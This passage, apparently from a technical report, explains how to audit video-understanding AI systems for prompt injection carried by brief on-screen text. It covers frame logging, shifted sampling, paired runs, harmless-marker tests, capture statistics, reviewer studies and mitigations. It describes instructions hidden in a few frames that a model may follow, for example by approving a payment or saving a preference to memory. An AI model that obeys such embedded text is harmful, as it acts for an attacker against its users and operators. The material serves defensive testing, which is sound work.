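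These comparisons take little computation beyond decoding the file. They can locate a sudden change but can't determine whether it contains text, so they work best as a first step before text recognition.

#### Logging the frames

A frame log is the only one of the five methods that directly shows what reached the model. The log should contain each frame's number and time in the source file, plus a copy of the image after resizing. With only the frame number, a developer might not be able to tell that the letters were too small to read. If each resized image is 100 kilobytes, sixty take up about 6 megabytes. A developer who can't store users' footage could keep frame numbers and digital fingerprints of the images instead, and recreate the images later if the original file is still available.

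Developers who use OpenAI's models can keep this log themselves, while those who send video to Gemini depend on Google to keep it. Logging itself produces no false alarms, but it shows only that the model received the text, not that the model read or followed it.

#### Shifting the sampling points

If the software samples one frame per second, an auditor can shift the sampling points by a fraction of a second and run the same video again, so that the model receives different frames. If the answer changes sharply at one shift, it may depend on something shown only briefly.

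Google lets developers set a start offset in static mode, but the examples in its guide use whole seconds. At one frame per second, moving the start by a whole second probably wouldn't sample any new frames, because the software would still take each frame from the same point in the second. A tester can instead trim a few frames from the start of the file to shift the sampling points.

Evenly spaced shifts are more efficient than random ones. Ten runs, each shifted by another tenth of a second, should catch a three-frame insert once. Ten random shifts would catch it at least once only 65% of the time. In general, catching text that stays on screen for time d takes Δ/d evenly spaced runs, rounded up, where Δ is the sampling interval.

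At Gemini's default settings, ten runs on a one-minute clip use about 57,000 tokens for pictures and sound. One run at ten frames per second uses 43,500 and should also catch the insert, but it gives the model 600 frames instead of 60, so its answer may not represent how the deployed system would respond.

This method is likely to produce false alarms because a model's answers to the same question often vary from run to run, in wording or even in substance. Shifting also changes all the other sampled frames, so the answer could change because the model missed a gesture. The method finds nothing if the model receives the text but gives no sign of it.

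#### Comparing runs with and without the text

Paired runs isolate the effect of the text. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* uses them to test whether transcripts and recognised text help a model answer questions. It keeps the frames, model and settings the same and changes only the text added to the prompt. It also counts how many questions received added text, since a comparison can't show an effect if the added block is empty. An injection test needs the same count, because many runs with brief text will be identical to the runs without it.

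A tester who creates the insert should make three versions of each video, with the instruction, neutral text, or a blank card in the same frames. If the answer changes with the blank card, the interruption or the missing footage caused the change. A change that appears only with the instruction is caused by what the instruction says.

An investigator can test a suspicious upload by replacing the flagged frames with copies of a neighbouring frame and running both versions several times. At least one frame sampled from the unaltered version must contain the flagged text. Otherwise both runs will use the same pictures, and the file will appear safe even though it could still cause harm in another system. Paired testing also requires frames that have already been flagged, so it can confirm a scanner's finding but can't search an hour of video for unknown text.

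### A test with a harmless marker

A developer can measure a system's vulnerability in advance by inserting an instruction that asks only for a harmless marker, such as one of the random strings in the ARGUS benchmark. A simple program can check the answers for the marker, but automated judges make too many mistakes to measure rare events. The judge in Video-SafetyBench agreed with human raters 91% of the time but classed about 12% of safe answers as harmful. If a model followed the inserted instruction in only 5% of tests, false positives at that rate would outnumber the real cases. A second set of tests should use a harmless imitation of an action the product can take, such as approving a payment.

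The main variable is how long the instruction stays on screen, with the wording, lettering and user's request held constant. The table shows the capture probabilities the earlier formula predicts at 30 frames per second.

| Text duration | 1 sampled frame per second | 2 per second | 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3% | 6.7% | 17% |
| 3 frames | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 frames | 33% | 67% | 100% |
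| 30 frames | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90 frames | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The tester should also place the text in the first, middle and last third of the video, at a random moment within each third so that the inserts don't all line up with the sampling points in the same way. Comparing the thirds shows whether the model responds more to text in some parts of the video than in others. Timing could matter, since Zhou and colleagues found that identical subtitles had different jailbreak success rates on different random schedules.

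Five durations, three positions and three sampling rates make 45 combinations. With 100 different one-minute videos for each, the test takes 4,500 runs and about 57 million input tokens at Gemini's default settings. Adding the versions with neutral text and a blank card would triple both totals. A developer with a smaller budget could start with the deployed sampling rate and test other rates only if the model sometimes follows the marker.

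An audit also needs to test each sampling rate on some videos that show the text throughout. If injections succeed more often at higher sampling rates even in those videos, the model is responding to the larger number of frames, so a similar rise with brief text can't be due only to sampling the text more reliably.

### Measuring capture and following separately

Suppose the marker appears in 5% of answers. The text might have reached the model in 10% of runs, and the model followed it in half of those. Or the text might have reached the model every time, and the model followed it in 5% of runs. The overall rate is the same because

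P(marker appears) = P(capture) × P(following | capture),

where the second factor is the following rate. It includes any failure to read the text.

Because of this difference, a developer who knows only the overall attack success rate can't predict how changing the sampling rate would affect it. If the developer samples enough frames to capture every insert, the success rate could rise from 5% to 50% in the first case but would stay near 5% in the second. Sampling fewer frames might reduce successful attacks in the first case, but the model would be just as likely to follow any instructions that were captured.

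With a frame log, the tester can count the runs in which the model received the text. Without one, the tester can estimate the capture probability by also testing text that lasts exactly as long as the sampling interval. At one frame per second, text shown for one second should appear in exactly one sampled frame. The model then receives essentially the same stills as when a three-frame insert is captured, so the one-second test measures how often the model follows a captured insert. Dividing the overall rate at which the model follows three-frame text by this rate gives an estimate of the capture probability.

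This works only for evenly spaced sampling with a known interval. Rounding can occasionally put the text in no sampled frame or in two, and video compression might blur a very short insert more than a longer one. Separately asking the model to list all the text in the video can show whether a low following rate is due to illegible letters. These answers shouldn't count towards the following rate, because asking about text directs the model's attention to it.

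### How many runs are enough

If each run has an independent capture probability p, the chance that the model receives the text at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a 10% chance of capturing the instruction, 22 runs with independently chosen shifts give a 90% chance of capturing it at least once, and 44 runs give a 99% chance. Repeated runs of the same file with the same sampling points don't count toward these totals because they select the same frames.

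Measuring how often a model follows a brief instruction can take many more runs than confirming that it received the text once. If the model captures the instruction in 10% of runs and follows 20% of those it captures, the marker appears in 2% of runs, and a tester needs 114 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

A result of zero is therefore easy to overinterpret. If the marker never appears in 100 independent runs, the highest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is

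1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%,

using the usual 95% confidence level. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of runs gives almost the same answer. A rate of 3% would still mean 30,000 manipulated answers in a million similar videos.

The limit on how often the model follows text it receives is much weaker. At 10% capture, only about ten of the 100 runs include the text, and no successes in ten runs is compatible with a rate as high as 26%. To lower that limit to 1%, the tester needs about 300 runs in which the model received the text, which would take about 3,000 runs with three-frame inserts but only 300 with one-second text.

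Positive results are uncertain too. Five successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 1.6% and 11%, while 50 in 1,000 narrow the range to between 3.7% and 6.5%. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, so a thousand runs should use many different videos, because one unusually easy video could otherwise account for most of the successes.

### Testing human reviewers

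The audit needs human participants because text that fools a model isn't hidden if reviewers routinely notice it. They should watch the same copies of the videos at normal speed on their usual player and report any text they see. Each person should see only one version of a given video, since anyone who has found the text once will look for it again.

People who are asked to report text are more alert than they would be at work. A second group should therefore do their ordinary task, such as moderating or summarizing, and answer questions about text only at the end. The difference between the groups shows how much a warning helps. Both groups should also see clean videos and videos with a blank flash, so the tester can measure false reports.

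The tester should record separately whether the reviewer notices a flicker, notices that it contained text, and reads the instruction. Noticing a flicker is likely to stop the attack only if company rules require reviewers to step back through the frames.

Small groups give imprecise results here as well. If none of 30 reviewers notices an insert, as many as one in ten reviewers might still notice it. For each duration, the tester can then combine the results:

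P(unnoticed success) = P(capture) × P(following | capture) × P(no reviewer notices | following).

The last factor should come from the product's real workflow, because reviewers may never watch a video that the model has approved.

### What an adaptive system has to record

To audit a system that uses adaptive sampling, a tester needs a trace, which is a record of every loading step. The trace has to contain:

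- a fingerprint of the exact copy of the file, the model version and the user's request;
- the start, end, frame rate and resolution of each segment loaded;
- the numbers of the frames actually passed to the model, and any transcript or sound loaded with them;
- the order of the loading steps and of any other tools the model used.

*VideoBrain* (2026) describes a system whose requests could supply part of this record. The model starts with 16 evenly spaced frames. It can then request eight more evenly spaced frames from a range it specifies, or the four frames in a range that best match a written description. The range and the rounding rule are enough to work out which evenly spaced frames the model received. For frames chosen by description, the trace must also include the frame numbers, because the selection depends on how another program scored the frames.

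Gemini's documented trace shows that the model loaded video but not which part. Google's usage figures are a weak substitute. They count the tokens for frames, sound and transcript loaded in agentic mode separately from the model's reasoning tokens. If a request used 7,000 tokens for loaded material, it could have loaded at most 100 frames at 70 tokens each. This limit can sometimes rule out dense sampling of a whole video, but it can't show whether the model received a particular moment.

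A full trace would let the tester measure the probabilities in the earlier formula for adaptive sampling. If the model loads the marked moment in 20 of 100 runs, the estimate for that question is 20%. The tester could also use the order of steps to compare runs with an instruction to runs with neutral text, and find out whether text in one segment changes which segments the model loads next. Without a trace, an outsider can measure only how often the whole attack succeeds, and has to repeat the test for each kind of question users ask.

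### What to do after a positive finding

The right response depends on which method produced the finding. If a scan finds brief text, someone should look at the frame before acting against the uploader, since the text may come from an advertisement or an editing mistake. Meanwhile, the system can process a copy without those frames. If paired runs confirm that the text changed the answer, the operator should discard the answer and check what other systems did with the same file.

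The operator should also start a new conversation. Google keeps the video context for follow-up questions, so an instruction the model ignored in its first answer could still affect a later one. If the system has long-term memory, the operator also has to check anything the system saved after processing the video. In the shopping-agent experiment described earlier, a saved preference affected choices in a new session.

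When a marker test shows that a model follows captured text, lowering the sampling rate doesn't fix the weakness, and adding a warning to the prompt can make it worse. Training the model to ignore such text has worked better in published experiments, but for a commercial service, usually only the model's developer can do that.

Product developers can limit what an agent may do after it processes untrusted video. For the rest of that conversation, the agent could need a person's approval each time it tries to send a message, spend money, delete a file, change permissions or write to long-term memory. The approval screen should show the exact recipient, amount or file, because a manipulated model could write a misleading summary. The agent also shouldn't have access to private data it doesn't need for the task, especially if it can open web addresses or load remote images.

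A stricter design uses two models. One processes the video but has no tools and can return only fixed fields, such as a category and a timestamp. The other can use tools but never receives the frames or any free text from them. This keeps on-screen sentences from reaching the model that acts, but the first model can still choose the wrong category, so a loan approval or moderation decision based on it still needs an independent check.
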